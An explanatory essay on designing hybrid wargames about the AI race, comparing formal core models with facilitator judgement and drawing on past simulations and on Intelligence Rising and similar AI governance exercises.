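# Games that combine human teams with a formal model of the AI race

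## What a hybrid AI race game is

In a hybrid AI race game, teams of people play governments and AI companies competing to build advanced AI, while a mathematical model calculates the main consequences of their decisions. International relations scholars have run hybrid games since the late 1950s, but hybrid games about AI are newer and still largely at the design stage. Published AI race games use far less formal modelling than the design described below. For example, Intelligence Rising still relies heavily on the on-the-spot judgement of the person running it, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025).

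A hybrid AI race game might have four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, and one leading AI company from each country. Each turn represents six months. Each team meets in private and records its decisions on a sheet. In one turn, the American company puts 60 of its 100 units of money into capability (research that makes its AI systems more powerful), 10 into safety, and 30 into compute (the computing power to train and run AI systems). The Chinese company puts in 40, 30 and 30. The American government pays for inspectors, and the Chinese government subsidises chip factories.

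The facilitator, the person or team running the game, enters all four sheets at once, so no team can react to another within the turn. The model then calculates how much compute each company now owns, how capable its best system now is, and the probability that deploying that system causes a catastrophe (the accident risk).

Each team hears only what it could plausibly know. The American company learns its own position exactly and gets a rough estimate of its rival's. The American government learns what its inspectors could have found, which may not include that the company's accident risk has doubled. Then the teams talk. The Chinese company offers to open its safety budget to inspection if the American company does the same. The Americans accept, but privately agree to relabel some capability work as safety. Each team then starts a new sheet, with the compute they bought and the risks they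 ran last time carried over.

### The basic terms

This kind of activity is usually called a wargame, even when it involves no combat. The Naval Postgraduate School uses Peter Perla's 1990 definition of a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare, without real forces, in which events and the opposing players' decisions affect each other. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* extends the idea from warfare to conflict or competition generally. It requires players to make decisions, face challenges in making them, and respond to the consequences. An AI race easily meets the second requirement because rivals, scarce compute and poor information all make a team's decisions harder.

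A tabletop exercise is a looser, discussion-based game in which participants play roles and a facilitator describes the results. The *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario in an informal setting. In the most basic version, the scenario stays the same whatever the participants say, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA. Governments already use the format for AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials per session played Cabinet members.

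In wargaming, adjudication is the step that determines the results of players' moves. Methods range from free to rigid. In free adjudication, CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* explains, referees watch the players, use their own expertise to decide the results, and describe the new situation. In fully rigid adjudication, the rules determine every result, so no referee is needed. Most wargames mix rules with expert judgement, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation.

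A formal model is a description of part of the world that is exact enough to calculate with. *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project* (Thorson, 1974) breaks such a description into a set of objects and the relations among them. For AI, the objects might be companies and their stocks of compute, and one relation might fix how next year's stock depends on this year's spending. A race model is a formal model of competitors developing a risky technology, in which speed and safety draw on the same resources, so a company that spends more on checking its system has less to spend on finishing first.

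The core model is the set of equations in a hybrid game that updates the state of the world each turn. A designer may adapt it from a published race model, but usually uses only part of that model. A race model normally includes behavioural assumptions, which are claims about how the competitors choose (for example, that each company picks the level of safety that maximises its expected profit). Where people play the companies, the designer has to remove the equations that encode these assumptions and keep the ones that describe how technology and the world respond.

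### What the players do and what the model does

The best place to see this division of labour at the level of equations is an old game with no AI in it. In the Inter-Nation Simulation, which Harold Guetzkow and associates developed at Northwestern University, people governed imaginary nations and a set of formulas handled the economy and much of domestic politics. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, sets the formulas out. Each nation has a stock of resources, which its leaders divide among consumption, investment and military force. The output of each sector is a simple product:

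output = share of resources × total resources × productivity of the sector

With a productivity of 1.4, an allocation of 100 units to consumption yields 140. Investment feeds back into the stock, which also wears out:

next turn's resources = this turn's resources + investment output − (wear rate × this turn's resources)

The wear rate is 2, 5 or 10 per cent, chosen at random with equal probability. If a nation with 1,000 units invests 10 per cent of them at a productivity of 1, it gains 100 units and loses 20, 50 or 100, so it starts the next turn with 1,080, 1,050 or 1,000. Since wear averages about 5.7 per cent, a government that invests only 5 per cent at that productivity will tend to shrink, even if no player intends it or notices at first.

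Politics works in a similar way. Public satisfaction is an average of how well people live and how secure they feel. If it drops below a threshold, revolution becomes possible, with a probability that depends on the political system and on how much of its force the government reserves for internal control. A revolution destroys a fifth of the nation's resources. A team that cuts consumption sharply to buy weapons can therefore trigger a revolution that no rival or facilitator planned.

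The core model of an AI race game has to apply the same arithmetic to every team, so that 10 units of safety spending reduce risk by the same amount whether the facilitator likes or distrusts the company. It also carries the state of the game from turn to turn. Compute bought in the second turn is still there in the sixth, and so is a safety problem that everyone has stopped talking about. The results can still be wrong, because the model will apply a mistaken formula to every team in every turn.

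Bremer set out to replace the human participants in the Inter-Nation Simulation with a program, which meant programming everything they had done: setting national goals, forecasting what other nations would do, trading, granting aid and getting into diplomatic conflicts. People do the same work in a hybrid AI race game, with a good deal more concealment. They decide what their side would count as winning, which promises to make, and whether to keep them. They can also invent moves that no equation has a term for, such as proposing a jointly owned laboratory or threatening to publish a rival's model.

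This leaves the facilitator with a job even in a heavily computed game, and that job is part of the design. Thorson points out that when people and a computer run a simulation together, some of its operating rules are written in a programming language and some in ordinary English. On Thorson's definition, changing either set produces a new simulation, so two sessions with the same equations but different instructions to the facilitator are, strictly, different games.

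### The hybrid and its neighbours

Several other kinds of game and simulation look similar from a distance. They differ in who chooses strategy and in what settles the results.

| Kind | Who or what chooses strategy | Who or what settles the results |
|---|---|---|
| Pure model | Equations | Equations |
| Hybrid game | People | Mainly equations; the facilitator rules on the rest |
| Free role-play | People | The facilitator |
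| Game with language-model players | A language model, for one side or for all | A facilitator, rules or equations |
| Human-run game with display software | People | The facilitator |

Krend (1970), in *A Reconstruction of Oliver Benson's "Simple Diplomatic Game"*, made the first of these distinctions, dividing simulations into all-human, human-machine and all-computer. Benson's 1959 program is all-computer. A user names an aggressor, a target and an intensity from 1 (a diplomatic protest) to 9 (all-out war). The program then calculates how every other state reacts, based solely on the assumption that states act to recover lost power. In a hybrid game, people choose the reactions instead, and they may decide that the lost power is not worth a fight.

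Human players do not necessarily make a simulation more realistic. Bremer compared two versions of the Inter-Nation Simulation, one played by people and one run by programmed rules, with real nations to see how well each reproduced the relationships between a nation's characteristics and its behaviour. The all-computer version matched the real pattern in about two-thirds of the relationships, and the version with human players in just under half. This is one comparison of one game, and it concerns broad statistical patterns, which are not where bargaining and deception would show up best. Still, it is evidence against the claim that human players add realism. A better argument for including them is that they do things the rule-writer did not think of, which a measure of average resemblance largely misses.

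At the opposite extreme, a facilitator decides everything. Intelligence Rising began as a free-form role-play in which an expert narrated the result of every action, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising* page. The AI Futures Project built a more structured, month-by-month role-play, which the public can join through the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. In a free-form game, the facilitator can answer any move, however strange. But no written rule connects, say, a company's safety spending to the disaster in the final turn, so nobody can change the rule and see whether the disaster still happens.

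Hybrid games cover part of the range between these extremes. RAND, the American research organisation, set up a Strategy Assessment Center to combine the best features of political-military gaming and analytic modelling. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) describes the resulting system, in which a computer could replace any or all of the players. An AI race game can work the same way, using one core model whether people play all, some or none of the roles, though only the sessions with people are hybrid games.

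### Language-model players and display software

Much recent work on AI and wargaming automates the players, the half of the game that a hybrid leaves to humans. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models, the AI systems that generate text, with human experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) let a single AI player stand in for all the participants of a tabletop exercise about AI incidents. A session that takes a small group twenty minutes or more finished in under a minute. The CIA and the investment organisation In-Q-Tel have also collaborated on a project involving such players, which Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues describe in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025).

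People disagree about whether a game without human players is still a wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation holds that it is computer-assisted analysis, not a wargame. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) argues that for some purposes a comparably intelligent and adaptive AI can make the decisions within the spirit of wargaming. The source of the choices matters more than the label. A language model's choices come from its training, which adds a second set of assumptions to those in the core model, and these are much harder to read than equations. For the same reason, a language model that narrates results in place of the facilitator is not a core model. It may explain fluently why compute doubled, but the explanation isn't based on a stated relation that anyone can inspect.

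Whether a game has a core model is also separate from whether it uses computers. The online version of Intelligence Rising ran on Google Slides and Discord, neither of which calculates the effects of a policy. People can also apply exact rules without a computer, as the Naval Postgraduate School notes, and NATO's list of wargame types includes rigid Kriegsspiel, in which rules and mathematical tables determine the results of players' moves. A game has a core model, on screen or on paper, if anyone with the teams' sheets, the equations and the record of any random draws could work out its figures. If the facilitator types in a figure because it seems about right, the software only displays it. A spreadsheet that only subtracts spending from budgets isn't a core model either, because it doesn't calculate what the spending achieved.

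### The central problem

The outcome of a hybrid game may only reflect its designers' assumptions, because the designers wrote the equations. Suppose a designer decides that accident risk climbs steeply once safety falls below a fifth of spending, and two companies in a hurry spend a tenth. The catastrophe that follows is not evidence that real AI development is dangerous, because the designer wrote the rule that caused it. The numbers in such rules often have little basis. Krend reports that the weights in Benson's program came from intuition because there was no theory to guide them. The same circularity can arise in games with hardly any equations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then that companies outpaced governments in most games. The players did contribute to this result,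 since the governments could have acted early and mostly did too little, but the speed of the companies was a premise. A game can also reveal gaps in its model, as a crisis game in Seoul did, which Davis recounts in *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (2017). It is difficult, for both designers and readers, to tell which parts of a hybrid game's result came from the players and which were already in the equations.

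## Deciding whether the game needs a computer model

A core model takes time to build, and once it is running, its results settle questions that players and facilitators could otherwise argue about. Whether it is worth building depends on the organisers' purpose. A company training new policy staff, a researcher collecting expert opinion and a ministry comparing two inspection schemes might all want an AI race game, but only the ministry clearly needs a model.

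Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in policy games at RAND, sorted the games that inform policy into four kinds, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. Alternative conditions games vary the conditions under which players make decisions, to see how the decisions change. Innovation games are used to look for options that break with the status quo, and evaluation games are used to judge what participants do against a normative standard. Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching, which is a separate purpose, but its open-ended moves also make it useful for exploring possible futures.

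### What a core model adds for each purpose

The case for a core model is strongest in an alternative conditions game. Suppose the ministry wants to know whether inspectors make companies spend more on safety, and runs ten games with inspectors and ten without. The two sets of games should differ only in the inspectors, but a human judge may introduce other differences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators of Intelligence Rising varied in how they decided how safe an advanced AI system was. If a stern facilitator happened to run most of the games with inspectors, the teams in those games would learn that carelessness ends badly, and would spend more on safety for a reason unrelated to inspection.

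A core model removes that difference between judges, but some results are still more informative than others. Differences in the teams' spending come from the players, while differences in the number of catastrophes also come from the equation that turns spending into risk.

The case for a computer model is weaker in a system exploration game, because the organisers want to find out what the experts believe, and a core model already contains what the designer believes. If a room of chip specialists sees a calculated figure for Chinese compute in 2029, they may spend much of the session correcting it. Some of that is useful, since an expert who calls the figure too high has to say why. But a rough model, played by hand before anyone programs it, will provoke the same objections at much lower cost. RAND did something like this in a study of deterrence in space, according to a game designer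 writing in War on the Rocks. The researchers had an initial model of the choices by which a country could escalate or calm a conflict. A program to examine thousands of cases would have been expensive, so they used a game to check the model first.

Putting a model at the core of the game does the most harm in innovation games, because the facilitator has to work out by hand the effects of any move its equations don't cover. Players soon notice that ordinary moves get an immediate answer and unusual ones a long pause, which discourages the unusual moves the game is meant to produce. The model is more useful after the session, when an analyst can express the two or three most promising ideas as changes in spending or information and test whether they lower accident risk under a range of assumptions.

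Whether an evaluation game needs a computer model depends on the standard used to judge the teams. If a government's plan has to keep accident risk below 1 per cent for five years, the game needs a model that calculates the risk in the same way for every team. A checklist is enough to judge whether ministers consulted the right agencies within a day. A team that works out the model's formula can score well with a bad plan, a problem that a checklist mostly avoids.

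Teaching games are the hardest case to decide. A model can show students how quickly small differences compound, which intuition gets badly wrong. If two companies each start with 100 units of compute, and one grows its stock by 20 per cent every turn while the other grows its stock by 30 per cent, someone who adds up the increases will expect stocks of 260 and 340 after eight turns, a lead of about 30 per cent. Compounding gives 430 and 816, so the second company has nearly twice as much as the first. A facilitator who estimates the results without a model could easily make the same mistake and teach the wrong lesson.

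But students need to see where the figure came from. The foreword to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* says that computer wargames displaced manual ones in the 1990s, and that computers too often hide how they reached a result, so nobody can learn from it. It adds that many senior leaders expect a wargame to be an electronic oracle that passes or fails their plans. For most classes, a few formulas that students can work through on paper, as simple as those of the Inter-Nation Simulation, will teach more than a sophisticated program on the facilitator's laptop.

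### The jobs computers do in defence games

Whether a game needs a computer model depends more on the job the computer would do than on the size of the game. The largest defence wargames involve tens to hundreds of participants and cover logistics, diplomacy and the aftermath of a conflict as well as combat. Even these are mainly manual exercises, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), with computer tools for some of the detailed refereeing.

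The simplest job for a computer is bookkeeping. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes the Center's Systems Monitor, a program that kept the game's records and worked out whose move it was and how long ago the last move had been. Bookkeeping requires no assumptions about how the world works, so almost any game can safely use a computer for it.

A computer can also calculate results for a human adjudicator, who can reject them. Some of this work can happen before the game. The US Naval War College holds forums at which military and scientific experts settle the probabilities of common engagements, such as a ballistic missile against a surface ship, and enter them in look-up tables for its adjudicators. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes the practice and suggests that simulations could help fill the tables.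 An AI race game could have a similar table, giving a range of accident risk for each level of safety spending. The table would serve as advice if the facilitator may depart from it, and as a core model run on paper if not.

With automatic adjudication, the computer's results go straight to the players. The Strategy Assessment Center's Force Agent worked this way, tracking military forces worldwide and computing the results of combat. Automation makes the game faster and more consistent, but it removes the stage at which a person might notice an absurd result. Organisers can still override the computer, as they notoriously did in the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002.

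Finally, a computer can play a side or advise the people who play it. Both uses add assumptions about how sides make choices, which a core model is meant to leave out. In the Mosaic wargames, which the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, was running in 2019, a program called the Controller advised the American team. It took a few high-level preferences from the team, such as how much risk it would tolerate, and returned a menu of ways to assign its forces. The program was a fairly simple heuristic that scored each unit with a standard combat equation. It used the team's imperfect information, whereas the adjudicators knew the true situation.

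OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019) reports that the teams readily accepted the recommendations, although the designers had prepared for a revolt. Some players also credited the Controller with features it didn't have. The designers called these findings preliminary. The teams may have accepted the recommendations because those that took longer to choose lost combat effectiveness, in some cases as much as 40 per cent. That penalty is a weaker explanation for the imagined features. They suggest that the facilitator of an AI race game should tell the teams what the core model leaves out, because some of them will assume it is complete.

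### SAFE: budgets without a computer

The closest ancestor of the AI race game's budget sheet is SAFE (Strategy and Force Evaluation), a manual game that people at RAND played six times in 1962. Two sides, the United States and the Soviet Union, each planned their military forces over ten years, working from given policies, budgets and limited intelligence about each other. The game showed the strategic consequences that would follow if everyone acted rationally. It had no role-playing, and its designers did not try to represent bureaucratic rivalry or delay.

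SAFE was meant to orient its players, not to forecast. However, *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compared the forces SAFE's players had planned with those the two countries later built. It found four main reasons for the differences: policies changed in unforeseen ways, technology changed in unforeseen ways, the menu of choices was too short, and the game let both sides develop new weapons and scrap old ones unrealistically fast. The game made no allowance for normal delays or for the secondary uses that keep ageing systems in service.

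Only the last of these is plainly a fault in the arithmetic, and a better formula, worked out by hand, could have corrected it. An AI race game will repeat the mistake if money spent on compute in one turn becomes a working data centre in the next. The short menu is a design problem, and a computer would probably have made it worse, because every extra option would have needed programming. Human teams playing governments can supply changes of policy, provided the rules let them change course. Neither the players nor the equations offer much protection against unforeseen technology, which is a serious gap in a game about AI.

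Brown and Paxson went on to suggest an improved, semi-automated planning game, but RAND has continued to make tabletop budget games. One of them, Hedgemony, uses dice and event cards. It sets the United States and its allies against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, and gives the American player a yearly budget that rises and falls. The Washington Times (2020) reported that James Mattis commissioned the game as US defence secretary to help prepare the 2018 National Defense Strategy. Evidently a game about allocating scarce resources can serve a senior customer without using a computer.

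### The RAND Strategy Assessment System: programs in the players' seats

The Strategy Assessment Center took automation much further, in software that became known as the RAND Strategy Assessment System. The project began after the US Department of Defense concluded, by 1979, that American analysis of nuclear strategy was too often shallow and asked for a fundamentally new approach. Davis and Winnefeld thought that human war games included much that modellers ignored, such as the role of smaller countries and how nuclear weapons influence conflicts in which nobody fires one. But human games were also slow and undisciplined, covered only one scenario at a time, and could not be reproduced.

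The researchers wrote programs to play the roles in the game. The Red Agent played the Soviet Union and the Blue Agent played the United States. The Scenario Agent played every other country, using fairly simple rules to determine whether a country would grant bases to a superpower, ask for its help or join the war. The Force Agent then computed the results. People could still take any of these roles for all or part of a game.

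Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, explain how to model a superpower's leadership. The analyst starts with a short essay on one imagined leadership's world view, grand strategy and temperament. The analyst then prepares a checklist of attributes, such as the leadership's willingness to use nuclear weapons and its view of the opponent, and draws rough decision trees for a few key situations. The analyst uses this material to write a very large number of if-then rules. In one of the paper's examples, a Soviet leadership treats NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe.

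The program assessed the situation, projected it forward, set objectives and chose a war plan. It could then test the plan by running a smaller game inside the main one. The inner game used the program's assumptions about its opponent, which could be wrong, so the program could make mistakes that a real government might make. Since nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis, the researchers planned several Soviet versions, nicknamed Ivan 1, Ivan 2 and so on. The American versions were called Sam.

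The system was meant mainly for analysis without human players. In 1982 an interim version ran illustrative experiments on a war that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and ended in an intercontinental nuclear exchange. Davis and Winnefeld doubted that "war gaming" was the right name for their method, because the analyst controlled the variables instead of relying on inconsistent human teams.

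Two of its other intended uses are closer to a hybrid game. A programmed Soviet leadership could stand in for the Red team, so that successive human Blue teams would face the same opponent. Building a model could also help experts find the source of a disagreement. Davis and colleagues imagine two people who disagree about whether a leadership would use nuclear weapons. When they have to write the rule, they discover that they disagree about how plausible the situation is.

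The main limitation was a lack of evidence. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that there were no real experts to copy, because superpower crises had been few and superpower wars had never happened. The prototypes hadn't faced thorough scrutiny either. The supporting evidence came from several seminar games, some of whose participants had long experience of policymaking or political-military gaming. These games convinced the researchers that the models captured most of the issues the participants thought important, though the researchers called this conclusion subjective. The conclusion is also modest, because a program can raise the right issues and still make the wrong choice.

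Anyone who programmed a Chinese government for an AI race game would have to base its rules on what some analysts expect, because no country has yet run such a race to its end. A programmed rival still makes sense when there aren't enough people to fill the seats, or when every group in a comparison has to face the same opponent. Players and readers need to know which seats were played by programs, and it would be worth repeating the comparison with more than one version of the programmed rival.

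### The dispute over technology in wargames

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, of the Naval War College's War Gaming Department, wrote in reply to critics who say the college ignores modern data science. They regard a wargame as a way of studying how people decide under stress, in competition and with poor information. A more accurate calculation of whether a carrier sinks adds little to that, because what matters is how commanders respond when it does.

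They also think that calculation can do harm. Players can ask a human adjudicator to explain a ruling on the carrier and can dispute the reasons, but people often accept a model's ruling without question, a tendency known as automation bias. Detailed charts make the ruling look even more scientific. Yet the data on future wars are incomplete and speculative, and the assumptions that fill the gaps may be hidden deep in the code. Players may also stop thinking about the enemy and start trying to beat the machine. Compton and colleagues think the worst case is a simulation with programmed behaviour for thousands of enemy platforms. Small assumptions about the adversary compound over several days of simulated combat, and commanders leave with a false idea of how the enemy will fight.

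These arguments come from professional experience, and the article offers no experiment to support them. The Mosaic games give some support to the point about automation bias. Emery suggested in 2021 that abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the moral and human consequences of conflict. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports this as a hypothesis and describes a simulation designed with it in mind. If Emery is right, a team that sees catastrophe as a percentage in a spreadsheet will take more risks than one that hears the consequences described. An AI race game could easily test this by giving half its teams the figure alone and the other half the figure with a description.

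Paul Davis has argued the other side for about forty years. In *Game-Structured Analysis as a Framework for Defense Planning*, he wanted defence planners to think in structures like those of a global war game, and told modellers that their models would have to become strategic in perspective, flexible, transparent and interactive. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) propose families of models, simulations and wargames that inform one another. They would use AI to help players understand how an adversary sees a conflict, including its uncertainties and misperceptions. They also propose decision aids for players, with or without AI, based on theory, history, exploratory simulation and earlier games. Their article first appeared three years before Compton and colleagues wrote, but its position suggests several replies to them.

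A human adjudicator can be harder to inspect than a small computer model. Players can see the adjudicator's reasoning only if the adjudicator states it, and nobody can rerun the adjudicator with one belief changed. The game designer Volko Ruhnke points out that conflict games are themselves models, purposeful simplifications of how people interact. A game without a computer therefore still has a model, much of it in the adjudicator's head. The objection that computer models are black boxes is a good one against a simulation of thousands of platforms, but it is much weaker against a core model of a dozen equations that fits on a handout.

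The complaint about programmed adversaries also doesn't apply to most hybrid games, because people play every side. Ruhnke thinks human players are useful in this role because humans tend to be good at simulating humans.

The objection about data is much harder to answer, and it applies more strongly to an AI race game than to a naval one. A navy can fire test missiles and track real submarines, but nobody can measure the probability that an AI system that doesn't exist yet will cause a catastrophe. Compton and colleagues do accept models for one task during play, working out which sensors can detect which forces, because physics largely determines the answer. The closest equivalent in an AI race is the stock of compute, which can be estimated from chip prices, factory capacity and the roughly known time it takes to build data centres. There is no comparable basis for modelling how safety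 spending affects accident risk. A designer who takes the objection seriously could use the core model to calculate compute stocks with some confidence, run accident risk under several rival formulas, and state that the choice of formula is an assumption.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Compton and colleagues would use simulations to prepare the look-up tables and AI to sift the notes afterwards. Davis and colleagues built alternative Ivans because they distrusted any single forecast. The camps still disagree about how much of the calculation should happen during play, and whether software should represent an adversary's thinking at all. Not all RAND researchers expect much from AI. Frank and Bartels (2022), in *Adaptive Engagement for Undergoverned Spaces*, a collection on long-term competition where governance is weak, conclude that AI will matter in such competition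 but will have a limited effect on strategic decision-making.

Current practice is mixed. At the Naval War College in 2025, teams of experts still debated the results of engagements, with help from tables and dice. The European sessions for senior officials were tabletop exercises, while the CIA's project with In-Q-Tel automates the players. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies traditional wargaming practice in human adjudication to improving AI judges.

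### A decision rule

A question doesn't need a game if its answer would be the same with different players. Schwabe (1994) notes in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming, unlike many analytical techniques, is not a method for solving problems, and that a good game produces better understanding. If the question is how much compute a company could own in 2030 if its chip imports halved, the model should be used alone, since it can quickly calculate the answer under a thousand different assumptions.

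If people's choices do matter, the designer should next ask whether those choices depend on quantities that build up from turn to turn, faster or in more combinations than a facilitator can track fairly. If not, role-play is cheaper and more flexible. Otherwise, the designer should try to write down the relations involved, with a range for each uncertain number that an informed critic would accept as honest. A designer who can't do this would only be making guesses look precise, and is better off with a facilitator whose guesses everyone can recognise as guesses.

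A question that passes all these tests justifies a core model. The case is stronger if the organisers plan to compare several games, because most of the consistency a model provides has no use in a single session.

| Question | Best method |
|---|---|
| How much compute could a company own in 2030 if its chip imports halved? | Model alone |
| Whom would a president consult first after the theft of an AI system? | Role-play |
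| What new kind of agreement might two rival governments devise? | Role-play, then the model to examine the best ideas |
| Do companies spend more on safety when inspectors can see their budgets? | Hybrid game, in two arms |
| Do promises about safety survive once one company has twice the compute of its rival? | Hybrid game |
| How likely is a real AI race to end in catastrophe? | None of these |

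The last row is the question sponsors are most likely to ask. A model can show what follows from an assumed risk. If each deployment independently carries a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, then twelve deployments carry about a 31 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Putting human teams into the game may change the number of deployments, which is useful to know, but it provides no evidence for the 3 per cent figure.

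Designers who are undecided can start with role-play and a bookkeeping spreadsheet, and list every figure the facilitator has to invent. A relation that keeps appearing on the list, and that players keep arguing about, is the first candidate for an equation.

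## What existing AI race games calculate and what they leave to the facilitator

Several organisations run games about the race to build advanced AI. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Britain and the United States have been developing since 2017. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, runs a tabletop exercise that follows its AI 2027 scenario. RAND has a series of short crisis exercises called Infinite Potential, and in 2026 about forty people in Berkeley, California, tested a large role-play called The Endgame. Three questions help show how much of each game a model handles: what sets the pace of AI capability, what tracks compute (or whatever stands in for it), and what decides whether an advanced system is safe.

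| Game | Pace of capability | Compute or its equivalent | Safety of an advanced system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | A fixed chart of technologies, the players' research, and dice | One score per team covering researchers, data and chips | Safety research, a dice roll and the facilitator's judgement |
| AI Futures Project exercise | The AI 2027 forecast, unless players stop it | Rough shares of the world's compute | Dice set the AI's values, and a player acts on them |
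| Infinite Potential | The script | Nothing | The script, where it comes up |
| The Endgame | The facilitator | Nothing | The facilitator and the players on the AI team |

### Intelligence Rising

While Intelligence Rising was still a free-form role-play, its results depended on the facilitator's own view of how the world works, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019). One early game ended in 2035 with news reports that someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at any intellectual task. The reporters' sources were anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent confident that it was safe. The facilitator had decided how technology progressed, so those figures did not come from a written rule.

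The later, structured version usually has four teams: the US and Chinese governments, and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects, without knowing what the other teams have chosen. A policy action can be almost anything, from a treaty proposal to a cyberattack. Teams can't attend to everything with only two actions, so a government that uses both on winning an election has none left for AI that turn.

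The players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, gives each team four scores: hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. Research follows a technology tree, in which each technology becomes available only after the ones it depends on. For example, a general language model gives its developer an extra unit of research talent, and an automated propaganda tool adds a point of soft power. Talent produces research, and some technologies add talent, so an early lead can grow.

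Dice decide whether research succeeds. A team rolls one six-sided die for each unit of talent it puts into a project, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. If the project needs only one success, then for *n* units of talent:

chance of success = 1 − (2/3)ⁿ

One unit of talent gives a 33 per cent chance, three units give 70 per cent and six give 91 per cent. The first few units matter most, so a team with a lot of talent does better spreading it over several projects than putting it all into one.

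The top level of the tree leads to one of two forms of transformative AI. AGI, in this game, means a system that pursues goals as an agent. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) are a broad collection of specialised systems that together can do similar work. A team wins by developing either form safely, or by keeping one of its four scores three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops transformative AI with too little safety.

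How fast capabilities advance therefore depends partly on the players and partly on the tree the designers drew. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they set progress faster than their own median estimates so that participants would take fast progress seriously. The short timeline also kept the politics recognisable. To their chagrin, they later found that the accelerated pace was closer to reality than they had expected. A facilitator can speed up progress further by announcing that an outside company has made a breakthrough.

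Intelligence Rising tracks compute much less clearly. The score that players know as "AI talent" or "AI R&D" combines researchers, data and compute, so a team can raise it by offering visas to scientists or by building chip factories. But a Chinese blockade of Taiwan cuts off only the supply of chips, and the facilitator has to decide how many points of the combined score an American company loses. This question comes up often, since compute was the main reason for Chinese moves against Taiwan in about a third of the later games. At one participant's request, the designers eventually made a separate mechanism for compute.

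Whether an advanced system is safe depends on which safety technologies the players have researched and on a dice roll. Facilitators differ in how they determine the degree of safety. When several teams develop transformative AI in the final turn, each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of them fails. If each team has an 80 per cent chance of a safe system, the chance that every system is safe is 80 per cent with one team, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three. Adding teams raises the risk even when each system is equally likely to be safe, because the designers treated the failures as independent. If safety research is mostly public and every team uses the same methods, the systems might well succeed or fail together.

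The research rules are close to a core model, because the teams' allocations, the tree and the dice determine most of the technologies each team unlocks. But most decisions in the game are policy actions, and their results depend on the facilitator.

### A game that ended in two rolls

The rules and the facilitator's judgement combined in one online game of Intelligence Rising, which its facilitator and players later described in public. The American team spent six years of game time negotiating the "Singapore Agreement", under which each government would stop its own company from advancing AI capability and all four teams would share their safety research. The American players expected this to freeze the technology tree, but the facilitator then explained that companies outside the game, such as Sony and OpenAI, would carry on.

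That ruling changed everyone's incentives. The player running Alphabet began to worry that an outsider would reach transformative AI first. The Chinese team had been secretly building up cyber power and was close to winning through that alone. The Americans quietly agreed to ignore any research Alphabet did on cyber weapons, but Alphabet openly researched human-level decision-making instead, a step towards AGI.

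The Chinese team attacked Alphabet's servers and headquarters, destroying so much of its talent that Alphabet had only one unit left to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The American president responded with nuclear weapons, but China kept its cyber advantage because its network was already spread across many countries. The Chinese team then chose CAIS, spent years of game time validating its safety, and rolled a ten-sided die. The system was safe, and China used it to establish a communist world government.

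The facilitator's rulings before the two rolls probably mattered more than the rolls themselves. At the odds in the briefing, Alphabet's one remaining unit of talent had a one in three chance of succeeding, if one success was enough. If the facilitator had ruled that the attack left six units, the chance would have been 91 per cent, and the outcome would probably have depended on whether Alphabet's AGI was safe. The facilitator also chose in a hurry to use judgement rather than dice to settle whether Alphabet could keep its research secret. They said afterwards that dice should have settled this, and would have if the move had not come as a surprise.

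The players did things that are hard to program. While redrafting the Singapore Agreement, the Chinese player left out a clause against hacking, and an American player, under time pressure, signed the new draft without noticing. The same American player was unnerved by how easily the prospect of winning had worn down a commitment to cooperate. The rules allowed only for one team to win or everyone to lose, and this player wanted a version with a shared victory. Rules about winning are a kind of behavioural assumption, because they set what each side is supposed to want, though they don't force anyone to race.

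### What facilitators learned from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Thirty-eight were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, and usually had eight to twelve players. The other five had twenty to sixty players and took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. At least 39 of the games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

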